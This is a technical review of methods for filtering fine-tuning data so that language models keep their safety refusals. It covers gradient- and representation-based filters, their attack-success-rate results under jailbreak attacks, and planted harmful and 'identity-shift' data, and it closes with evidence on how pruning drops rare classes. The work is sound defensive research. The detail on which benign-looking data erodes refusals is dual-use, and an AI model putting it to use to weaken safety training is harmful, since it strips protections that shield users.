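A developer who adds no safety examples still has a selection problem, because the task data can undo a model's earlier safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens even with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of harmless instructions. A year later, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson found that a small part of such data can cause much of this loss of safety. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), He's team picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. Training on these raised the attack success rate (ASR) to over 70%, compared with 13% for a random 100. A disproportionate number of the chosen examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

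That test shows the effect of training a model on only the worst examples. It doesn't show that the remaining data is safe once those examples are removed.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how harmless data weakens refusals. The paper identifies two directions in Llama 3's internal states, one separating harmless prompts from harmful ones and the other separating answers that comply from answers that refuse. After harmless fine-tuning, the states for harmful prompts had barely moved along the first direction but had shifted much further towards compliance. Harmful and harmless prompts were also still easy to tell apart. The model apparently still recognized harmful requests but had become more likely to answer any request. This is plausible, since nearly every example in an ordinary instruction set rewards answering.

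### Filters that use gradients

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for every task example. The weights should be such that a model trained on the weighted task data also fits a separate set $A$ of safe examples:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{s\in A}\ell(\theta_w;\,s) \quad\text{where } \theta_w \text{ minimizes}\quad \sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task example $i$, and $\theta_w$ is the model trained with those weights. Pharmacist has a similar two-level structure, but it weights safety examples. To avoid retraining for every change of weights, SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the safe and task data together and the other on the task data alone. If an example has a loss of 1.2 under the first copy and 0.8 under the second, fitting the safe data has made it harder to fit, so its weight goes down. At the end, the developer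 keeps the examples with the highest weights.

Two copies of the model take a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues ran their experiments with a shortcut that treats the second copy's loss as zero. An example's weight then depends on its loss under the first copy alone, and falls more when that loss is higher. This is close to ranking examples by difficulty and dropping the hardest, so it removes examples the model predicts badly, whether they conflict with safety or are merely unusual.

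In the main test, the task data combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset with 22,000 potentially unsafe dialogues, and SEAL kept 80% of the combined data. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a score of 50% means no difference. On harmful prompts, Llama 3 scored 69.3% when trained on SEAL's selection and 56.3% when trained on a random 80% of the data.

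This setup suits the method because the unsafe dialogues made up about a fifth of the data, the same share that SEAL removed. The "safe" examples were another 112,000 instructions from SlimOrca, so a selector could do well just by distinguishing SlimOrca from the other source. When Shen and colleagues used harmless task data instead, most of the benefit disappeared. On the same harmful prompts, SEAL scored 52.6% and random selection scored 53.5%.

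Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, replace the safe dataset with a much simpler target. Aligned models usually begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", and models that comply often begin with "Sure". For a harmful prompt, let $S$ be the model's raw score for "I" as the first token minus its raw score for "Sure". A task example $x$ then gets the harmfulness score

$$\text{FIHS}(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_0;x)\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta S$$

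where $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $g$ is the training algorithm's rescaling of the gradient. This is the one-step estimate behind influence scores, aimed at a gap between two tokens. The higher an example's score, the more a training step on it narrows the gap. A single harmful prompt seems to be enough. Scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others.

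GradShield doesn't require the developer to decide in advance how many examples to remove. It first fine-tunes on all of them and filters only if the resulting model fails a safety test. To filter, it fits one or two bell curves to the examples' scores. With one curve, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. With two, it sets the cutoff between the groups. If the model is still unsafe after filtering, GradShield lowers the cutoff and fine-tunes again.

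Hu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 dialogue summaries. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the mixture led to an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%, which GradShield cut to 1% without lowering summary quality. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, did nearly as well, at 7%. It did much worse on 100 "identity-shift" examples, which can undermine refusals without overtly harmful text. Averaged over five runs, the ASR for these was 75% with no filter, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield. On four other tasks, with 100 test questions each, accuracy with filtering ranged from 3 points lower to 4 points higher than without it.

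The training data in all these tests contained a planted batch of damaging examples, which gives a filter a distinct group to find. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether GradShield protects a model from purely ordinary data such as Dolly, where the damage may be spread thinly over thousands of examples.

### SimpleLoRIF and a million examples

Reddy and colleagues made gradient scores cheap enough for very large pools. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, computes gradients only for the last four of the model's stacked blocks of layers. It compresses each layer's gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers and stores two lists, $u$ and $v$, whose product approximates that table. This takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

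$$s(z,z')=\sum_{\ell}\big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\big)$$

with the sum running over layers. SimpleLoRIF leaves out the Hessian because a filter needs only the order of the examples. Using a small model with 0.6 billion weights and eight GPUs, it processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 in about an hour.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples and scored each by its similarity to harmful, non-coding answers from a misaligned model. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, which is 0.5 by chance. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

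Those AUCs come from models already trained on the insecure code. Before that training, the same models gave AUCs of 0.431 and 0.552. The signal may therefore help to trace the cause of damage afterwards, but the developer couldn't have used it to predict the damage.

In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, and called the result SafeTulu. They trained each model three times. The table gives the average ASR under the GCG attack.

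| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Model judge's worst 20% removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| He's gradient filter | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, and refers to Qwen's drop from 47.7% to 37.0%. Under a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, the ASR fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on general knowledge, maths, code and medicine mostly stayed close to those from the full data, and over-refusal changed little. The paper includes a random baseline and repeated runs, so it provides some of the better evidence that a filter can help on unpoisoned data. The gains are moderate, however,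 and attacks on the three small models still succeed 30% to 41% of the time.

### Filters that use internal states

Reading a model's internal state takes less compute than calculating a gradient, because it needs only a forward pass and no backward pass. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the internal state to build a filter, LARF, in two stages.

First, they looked for the layer that most influences refusals. They wrote 110 harmless requests with alarming words, such as "kill time", then strengthened or weakened one layer's weights by 10% or 20% and counted refusals. A layer's score is the difference between the counts from strengthening and weakening it, divided by the size of the change. If strengthening a layer by 10% gives 37 more refusals than weakening it by 10%, the score is 370. The highest-scoring layer was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1,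 and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

Next, they take 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and average the states for each kind of answer at that layer. A task example with state $r$ gets the score

$$\cos(r,\, r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,\, r_{\text{safe}})$$

and the filter removes the examples with the highest scores.

DataShield works much like DataRx in reverse, looking for task examples whose answers comply more than the model's own. It averages the internal states over harmful answers and over refusals to the same 100 requests, and takes the difference as the compliance direction $v$. It uses the layer where the two kinds of answer separate best along $v$. For the three models above, those were layers 14, 14 and 19, each one later than LARF's choice, which may only reflect a different way of counting. The score is

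$$\text{CSS}(x)=\big(h(x,y)-h(x,y_{\text{own}})\big)\cdot v$$

where $h$ is the average state over an answer, $y$ is the answer in the training set and $y_{\text{own}}$ is the one the model would give.

Generating an answer to every prompt is slow, so DataShield uses the model's state at the end of the prompt instead of its answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting scores with GPT-4's ratings of compliance and found a correlation above 0.9. But each data point was the average for a whole dataset, and a score that separates a set of refusals from a set of helpful answers may still misrank two helpful answers from Dolly.

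Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how such scores relate to gradients. They start from the classical influence function but replace the target answer with a direction $v$ that stands for a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. If $a$ is the model's state at one layer, the influence of a training example $z$ on the trait is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

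Two simplifications reduce the compute this formula needs. The first drops the Hessian $H$. The second assumes that the test prompt and the training example respond to weight changes in the same simple way, which leaves $v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$, the part of the loss gradient that lies along the trait. Kowal and colleagues then replace that gradient with the difference between the state on the training answer and the state on the model's own answer, which gives a score of the same form as DataShield's. This replacement is a rough approximation, so the argument supports using the simpler scores but doesn't guarantee that they rank examples as the full formula would.

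The simplest version, a vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer too and scores an example by $v\cdot a(x,y)$. It also flags answers the model would already have given, even though training on those changes the model little.

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on four datasets designed to induce emergent misalignment: bad medical advice, insecure code, faulty maths and misaligned opinions. As in GradShield's tests, the harmful examples were planted. They made up half of each dataset, and the rest was benign. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models' answers less "evil", according to a model judge. The full formula worked best on all four datasets, and the faster versions often matched ordinary influence functions. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the version with the model's own answer took 142, and the full formula took 1,170.

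### Removing tokens instead of examples

All these filters keep or drop whole examples. TOSS, the method in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, selects individual tokens. The training loss is an average over the tokens of the answer, so a developer can give each token a switch $m_j$ that is 1 if it counts and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{\sum_j m_j}\sum_{j} m_j \log P_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

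Suppose an answer to a coding question opens with "Sure! I'd be delighted to help" and then gives a correct function. If a filter removes the whole example because of its opening, the function is lost too. Filtering by token could exclude only the opening from training, so the model would still learn from the code.

DataShield found that after training on high-risk examples, a model's answers to harmful requests changed most in their first few tokens. This makes it attractive to cut only a short piece from each training answer. But the finding shows where the damage appears in the model's output, and the training tokens that cause it could be anywhere in the training answer. If a long, helpful answer encourages compliance throughout, cutting a short piece would not remove the cause.

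### How the filters compare

The DataShield paper reports the broadest shared test. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. For each filter, they removed the 20% of examples it ranked riskiest and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer.

| Model and task data | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
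|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 16.25% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 42.50% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 43.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 66.75% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 53.75% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 55.25% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

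All three filters reduce ASR in every row, and DataShield always reduces it most. On Alpaca, it reverses 58% to 86% of the rise in ASR. On Dolly, it reverses only 29% to 48%, and Llama 3 still answers 60% of the harmful requests, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning. Much of the damage from Dolly must therefore come from the other four-fifths of the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and suggest combining LARF with safer training methods.

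The comparison doesn't include removing a random 20%, although random removal never lowered the ASR by more than 2 points in Reddy and colleagues' experiment. The table above leaves out two gradient filters from the comparison, one of them He's, because some of their results look like copying errors. One filter has identical scores on all three safety tests for two models, and the other's scores for Llama 3 on Dolly match Qwen's scores with no filter.

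SEAL's ranking also depends heavily on the test. It helped here, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment with 100 planted harmful examples, the ASR was 98% both with SEAL and with no filter. Nobody has compared SimpleLoRIF with LARF or DataShield on the same data, so it is too early to say whether gradients or internal states work better.

Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their filtered models learned the task, but Li and colleagues do for LARF. They removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from sets for code, medical questions and maths, and task scores stayed within 1 point of those after random removal. The safety benefit varied more. For code, LARF lowered the ASR by 4 to 6 points on all three models. For maths, the ASR fell by less than 1 point or not at all. For medical questions, it fell by about 5 points for Qwen2.5 but by under 1 point for the other two models. Among larger models,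 it fell by 6 points for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights and by under 1 point for two others.

The filters differ widely in running time. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, ranking 10,000 Alpaca examples for Llama 3 took LARF 10 minutes and DataShield 30 minutes on one GPU. He and colleagues' filter took 3.5 hours, and SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs. GradShield requires a full fine-tuning run first, and computing its scores then takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues shortened SEAL's running time by learning the weights with a smaller model, but this still took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours to fine-tune on everything.

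Adding safety examples is an easy alternative and sometimes works just as well. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, adding 100 of them cut the attack success rate from 75% to 8% with the identity-shift data, but only from 98% to 93% with the explicitly harmful data.

### What the filters throw away

The filters disagree about which harmless examples are risky, but LARF and DataShield both pick long answers. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked riskiest for Llama 3 had answers averaging 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole set, and about half of those answers went point by point. On Dolly, DataShield rates classification and questions about a supplied paragraph as low-risk. It tends to flag brainstorming and open questions as risky, though many developers want a general assistant to handle open questions well.

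By contrast, SimpleLoRIF tends to remove examples with short, direct answers. It more often removed simple requests to write a Python function and word problems solved by plain arithmetic, and kept more problems involving algebra or calculus. However, the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main parts of Tulu 3, and in one part they were 11% longer.

The filter also removed examples in which a tool failed at 1.71 times the usual rate. In one, the model tries to import a code library, gets an error and carries on without it. Such examples could be useful for teaching a model to recover from errors. But the filter removed only 7.9% of that part of Tulu 3 overall, so roughly six in seven of the tool failures stayed in. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. They didn't remove the tool failures alone and retrain, which would show whether those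 examples weaken refusals.

SimpleLoRIF removed English examples at 1.46 times the usual rate in one collection of conversations and 1.73 times in another. This is surprising because earlier work had linked fine-tuning in other languages to weaker safety. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's multilingual data may be very clean. Another possibility is that the unsafe reference answers are in English, so English examples resemble them more.

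The most worrying loss is of safety data. Tulu 3 includes examples that teach refusals, and SimpleLoRIF removed 39% and 41% of the two main safety collections, twice the overall rate. One removed example plainly refuses a request about illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF probably removed these examples because it measures only similarity to unsafe answers, and a refusal can share its topic with them. The ASR fell anyway, so the pool probably had more refusals than it needed. A developer whose task data contains only a few safety examples should exempt them from filtering.

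Some of the flagged data is also less harmless than its label implies. One of the Dolly examples that DataShield ranks as high-risk explains how to fake a fever with a light bulb to get out of school. Removing it might improve safety simply because the example teaches a model to help with deception.

### Dependence on the reference set

Every filter identifies risky examples by comparing them with some reference. LARF's 100 reference requests span 20 kinds of harm, which its developers say largely cover the categories in the test sets. LARF might work less well for an unusual harm, and Li and colleagues list the choice of reference examples as a limitation. Reddy and colleagues tested only SafeRLHF as the set of unsafe answers.

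It is also unclear whether a filter should compare examples with refusals as well as with harmful answers. When Li and colleagues used only harmful answers, LARF became worse at finding both risky and safe examples. But SimpleLoRIF uses only harmful answers and did better than He's filter, which uses both. The two gradient filters differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals.

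Hu and colleagues repeated GradShield's scoring with models that had already trained on some harmful data. The scores no longer separated harmful examples from benign ones, and models trained on the filtered data became harmful. A developer should therefore score new data with the original model, not a version already fine-tuned on doubtful data.

### Cutting deeper than a fifth

Most of these experiments keep at least 80% of the data, so they are weak evidence about how to choose a small task set. The most extreme tests, of LARF and DataShield, kept only 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples that LARF rated safest. Llama 3 trained on Dolly examples chosen this way had an ASR of 7.5% on DirectHarm4, compared with 55.25% when trained on a random 1,000 and 11.25% before fine-tuning. In a similar test, training on DataShield's safest 1,000 gave an ASR of 2%.

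LARF's safest Dolly examples have answers averaging just 14 tokens, which may partly explain why those results look excellent. A model trained on them may reply to a harmful request with a few useless words, which a classifier would count as safe. Neither paper reports how well these models perform any task, or compares them with models trained on the 1,000 shortest answers. Without that information, we can't tell how much better it is to choose examples by score than to simply choose short answers.

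When only 20% of the data was kept, random selection improved safety about as much as SEAL. Shen and colleagues selected from a mixture of SlimOrca and unsafe dialogues, and measured safety as the gain over training on the whole mixture. With 20% kept, the gain was 14.5 or 14.2 points for SEAL, depending on which model learned the weights, and 15.2 points for random selection. With 80% kept, SEAL gained 15.7 or 19.1 points and random selection only 5.0. A random fifth contains only about a fifth of the unsafe dialogues, and the model trains for much less time, so there may be little damage left for a selector to prevent. SEAL still had a small advantage on the task itself, with a gain of 4.7 or 3.3 points against 2.9 for random selection.

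Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to remove different amounts of training data for Llama 3.2 1B. The attack success rate fell from 38.0% with all the data to 33.7% with 10% removed and 30.3% with 20% removed, then rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. They conclude that beyond some point, no damaging examples are left and the filter starts to remove ones that support safety. Since the 20% cut had already removed two-fifths of the main safety collections, the 40% cut may have removed most of the refusals.

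## Why pruning drops rare examples, and evidence from image classifiers

A subset can lose a whole kind of harm by bad luck. Suppose a pool of 10,000 safety examples contains 20 about one rare harm, such as tampering with a pacemaker, and the developer keeps 500 at random. Each example has a 5% chance of surviving, so on average one of the 20 does. The chance that none survives is about

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

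If the pool contains ten rare harms of that size, the subset will miss three or four of them on average, and the chance that it includes all ten is about 1%. To be 95% sure of keeping at least one example of a given rare harm, the developer would need a random subset of about 1,400 examples.

Selecting examples by score can lose more rare examples than selecting at random. Suppose a selector keeps the 500 highest-scoring examples, which make up 5% of the pool. If the 500th has a score of 9.0 and all 20 rare examples score 8.8, the selector drops all 20, and running it again gives the same result. Real scores are more spread out, so suppose instead that they follow a bell curve. Random selection has a 36% chance of losing all 20 rare examples. If the rare examples score half a standard deviation below the rest on average, selecting by score raises that chance to 72%. If they score half a standard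 deviation above the rest, it falls to 7%. Small differences matter this much because the selector keeps only the top end of the curve.

A quota prevents the loss. If the developer sorts the pool into 50 categories and takes ten examples from each, ten of the 20 rare examples are certain to survive. Equal quotas are not the only option, though. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning*, derive how many examples $m_y$ to keep from each class $y$:

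$$m_y \propto (c_y\,\pi_y)^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

Here $c_y$ is the complexity of the class, $\pi_y$ is its weight in the final test, and $\gamma$ describes how fast the error shrinks as examples are added (½ for random sampling). If we treat the other 9,980 examples in the pool above as one class of equal complexity, and the test has the same mix as the pool, the subset should contain about eight rare examples, compared with one under random choice. A second or third rare example helps much more than another common one added to the 490 or so already there. The formula assumes that training then reweights the examples to match the test.

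### How scores push rare cases out

A model judge may give low grades to unusual text, because a request in slang or specialist vocabulary can look garbled and a good answer to it can look odd. The ChatGPT filter behind AlpaGasus unintentionally cut coding's share of the data by a third in this way.

Methods that select typical examples keep those closest to a cluster's centre. With only a few clusters, k-means will probably put 20 rare examples out of 10,000 at the edge of a larger cluster instead of giving them their own, so they rank near the bottom. Using more clusters helps if the rare examples resemble each other.

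Removing near-duplicates usually helps rare cases, because it thins out the common ones. But it can also merge requests that differ in one important detail, such as questions about a safe painkiller dose for an adult and for a baby. Rare examples may also come from a single template, so deduplication can remove most of them. Suppose it halves the pool to 5,000 and cuts the number of rare examples from 20 to one. A random sample of 500 will then contain no examples of that harm 90% of the time, compared with 36% before.

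### Rare or wrong?

Filters for label errors look for examples whose labels don't fit the rest of the data, and a correctly labelled rare example can look just like that. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, studied such examples in image datasets. They measured how far a model has to memorize the label $y_i$ of an image $x_i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } x_i \text{ after training with it}) - P(\text{correct on } x_i \text{ after training without it})$$

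If models that trained on an image label it correctly 90% of the time and models that didn't train on it label it correctly 20% of the time, its memorization score is 0.7. Feldman and Zhang estimated these scores for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes, by training 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data.

About 32% of the images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Some of the highly memorized images were unusual examples, and others were mislabelled or ambiguous. A filter that removed all of them as errors would therefore make the model less accurate.

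Feldman and Zhang support the explanation that data has a long tail, meaning many small groups of unusual cases. A model can do well on such a group only if it was trained on a member of it, and when there is only one member, nothing in the data shows whether it is a rare case or a mistake. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 888 test images that depended strongly on particular memorized training images, and 774 of these depended on just one. Removing those memorized images, at most 2% of the 50,000 training images, lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images and from 76.1% to 73.5% overall. The 888 images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop.

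Some of these links reflect how people collected the photos. The strongest links almost always joined near-duplicates or pictures from the same series, although more than 80% of the links were weaker than these. The score also takes too much computation to use as a routine safeguard. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that retrained only a model's last layer. It was 720 times faster, but it found 38 memorized images in CIFAR-100, while the full method found 18,099.

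A selector that keeps the hardest examples may protect rare cases, because models tend to predict them poorly, but it is also more likely to keep mislabelled examples for the same reason.

This protection depends on the choice of score. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a small language model, to detect sexist posts, which made up 20% of the 23,541 training examples. When they removed the 20% of examples that PVI (pointwise V-information) rated easiest, they removed almost every sexist post.

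The PVI formula suggests why. The score compares a model given the post with one trained only on the labels, and the second model would learn to give "sexist" a probability of about 0.2 and "not sexist" about 0.8. A non-sexist post can score at most $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$, even if the first model gives the correct label a probability of 1. A sexist post can score up to 2.3, and exceeds 0.32 once the first model gives the correct label a probability above 25%. Nearly all sexist posts could therefore count as easier than every non-sexist one, simply because they are less common.

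EL2N, another score, had the opposite effect. It measures the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, so a high value marks a hard example. Removing more than 25% of the data, starting with the hardest examples, eliminated most of the sexist posts. Removing up to half of the data at random did little harm.

### Pruning makes classes less even

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) compared ten pruning scores on ImageNet, where the classes start out nearly equal in size. Pruning by any of the scores made the class sizes less equal, whether it removed the easy images or the hard ones, but random pruning did not. This happened because some classes consisted mostly of low-scoring images and others mostly of high-scoring ones, so any cutoff removed a much larger share of some classes than of others.

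To address this, they made sure each class kept at least half the images it would have had if they had pruned all classes equally, and this improved accuracy. The same rule would not protect the rare harm in the pool of 10,000. Equal pruning leaves it one example, and a minimum of half an example doesn't guarantee that the example is kept. A safety developer would need to set a minimum number of examples for each category rather than a minimum share.

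The damage also depends on how much the selector removes. When Sorscher and colleagues kept 80% of ImageNet, accuracy on individual classes hardly changed, though it dropped very slightly for the hardest ones. In their theory and experiments, keeping the hardest examples beats random choice when data is plentiful but does worse when data is scarce, because the model has not yet learned the basics from easy examples. So at small budgets, the rule most likely to keep rare cases may lower overall accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, and many safety subsets are far smaller than that.

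Difficulty scores did not favour rare classes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with three-dimensional objects either. One of their datasets had 6,747 training examples in its largest class and 44 in its smallest. Selecting by loss or EL2N favoured the common classes. Selecting by distance between embeddings was more even but still took too few examples from some classes.

### DRoP: quotas based on errors

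*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) reports the accuracy of the worst class as well as the average. Most of its tests used datasets with equal class sizes, so the classes at risk were hard rather than rare. The clearest failure came from Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the images whose predicted probabilities fluctuate most during training. On CIFAR-100, it was arguably the best selector by average accuracy. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed entire classes, and it tended to cut hard classes most.

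DRoP sets a quota for each class according to how often a preliminary model gets it wrong. If $d$ is the share of the whole dataset to keep and $r_k$ is the model's accuracy on class $k$, the share of that class to keep is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k (1-r_k)\frac{N_k}{N}$$

where $N_k$ is the size of the class and $N$ is the size of the dataset. Suppose two classes have 500 images each, the model's accuracy is 90% on one and 60% on the other, and the developer wants to keep half of the data. DRoP keeps 100 images from the first class and 400 from the second. If a quota exceeds the number of images in a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and shares out the remaining places among the others.

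The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-class accuracy. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. GraNd keeps the images with the largest gradients, and Forgetting keeps those the model most often learns and then gets wrong again.

| Selection | CIFAR-100, 50% kept | CIFAR-100, 30% kept | TinyImageNet, 50% kept | TinyImageNet, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 | 53.6 / 10.0 | 47.8 / 8.7 |
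| GraNd | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 | 48.7 / 12.4 | 30.4 / 1.0 |
| Forgetting | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 | 48.1 / 9.5 | 25.9 / 1.0 |
| DRoP quotas, random within classes | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 | 51.3 / 20.0 | 45.8 / 16.2 |
| DRoP quotas, GraNd within classes | 55.9 / 30.1 | 35.5 / 15.0 | 48.6 / 10.7 | 29.9 / 4.7 |
| DRoP quotas, Forgetting within classes | 64.8 / 34.0 | 58.2 / 32.0 | 42.8 / 12.7 | 22.1 / 1.3 |

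Training on all the data gave an average accuracy of 70.0% and a worst-class accuracy of 35.8% on CIFAR-100, and 61.6% and 17.8% on TinyImageNet. Training on half of either dataset, chosen using DRoP's class quotas and random selection within each class, raised worst-class accuracy but lowered average accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Average accuracy was only 1 to 2 points lower than with plain random pruning.

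The existing selectors don't always widen the gap between classes. On half of CIFAR-100, both GraNd and Forgetting gave higher accuracy on the worst class than random selection did. On 30% of TinyImageNet, both gave only 1% accuracy on the worst class, but average accuracy also fell sharply, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong.

Worst-class accuracy is also a noisy measure. Vysogorets and colleagues tested each CIFAR-100 class on about 50 images, so the gain from 35.8% to 45.3% means about five more images were classified correctly. But across three datasets and three subset sizes, adding DRoP's quotas to random pruning raised worst-class accuracy in eight of nine comparisons.

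Once the quotas are set, random choice within each class works better than choosing by difficulty. Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Two classes lie along a line, one twice as spread out as the other, and a classifier separates them with a single cutoff. With equal numbers of examples, it misclassifies 4.8% of the tighter class and 12.1% of the more spread-out one. Randomly removing half of the tighter class moves the cutoff towards that class, and both error rates become 9.1%. A selector that removes the most typical examples also takes more from the tighter class, but it keeps the examples near the cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't move and the error rates stay unequal.

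### Cuts that help the minority

Pruning can also improve results for a minority. Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, draw a new subset at every pass through the data. The number of examples they take from class $j$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p_j E_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the class's share of the pool and $E_j$ is the total loss on its examples in the previous pass. If the losses settled down, this rule would keep a share of each class in proportion to its average loss, much as DRoP does with error rates. Within a class, RCAP samples at random but gives examples with a higher loss a better chance. It also caps each example's loss, so that likely label errors don't dominate.

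The table shows worst-group accuracy when each method trains on 10% of the data at a time. The last column comes from an earlier version of DRoP, which chooses one subset and keeps it.

| Dataset | All data | RCAP | New random 10% each pass | Earlier DRoP, fixed 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 48.3% | 35.3% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 20.7% | 26.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
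| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 79.1% |
| CelebA | 90.1% | 91.2% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| iNaturalist | 69.7% | 68.5% | 0.7% | 65.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, which each have a large and a small class, RCAP beat training on all the data by about one point, averaged over three runs. However, Hassan and colleagues used a different sampling setting for each dataset and subset size, and a poor setting led to sharp drops on Waterbirds and CIFAR-100. The result is more convincing for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photos whose largest group has 196,613 images and whose smallest has 381. With random subsets, accuracy on the worst group fell almost to zero, while RCAP nearly matched training on the full data.

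Hassan and colleagues attribute the gains to RCAP discarding mostly majority images and keeping most or all of the minority. A single pass that keeps a tenth of the images can't do this, because a tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images and its smaller class has about 1,110. But training makes 300 passes with a new draw each time, so it can include most of the minority at some point. RCAP therefore saves training time, but it needs the whole labelled pool throughout, and its results provide little evidence about a fixed subset of 10%.

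*Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in image datasets where only some images have labels. Its selector removes redundant images from common classes and images whose guessed labels are unreliable, but rarely removes any from the rare classes. In both cases, the pruning rule accounts for how the model treats different classes, unlike a single ranking of the whole pool.

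### What carries over to language models

The survival arithmetic applies to any pool. Quotas are harder to apply to safety data, because image datasets come with class labels and safety pools often don't. A developer can have a language model assign harm categories, as Pham and colleagues did, but someone has to write the list of categories first. DRoP also needs an accuracy figure for every class. With 20 examples of a rare harm, the developer might hold back five for testing, and accuracy measured on five examples can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

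A category can also contain rare cases. In Waterbirds, 95% of the water birds appear in front of water and 95% of the land birds in front of land, so a model can do well on average by looking at the background. The results for RCAP appear to treat each kind of bird as one group, which would hide poor accuracy on water birds photographed on land. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) treated the four combinations of bird and background as separate groups. As random subsets got smaller, average accuracy stayed high but accuracy on the worst combination fell substantially, even though the selection procedure balanced the two kinds of bird.

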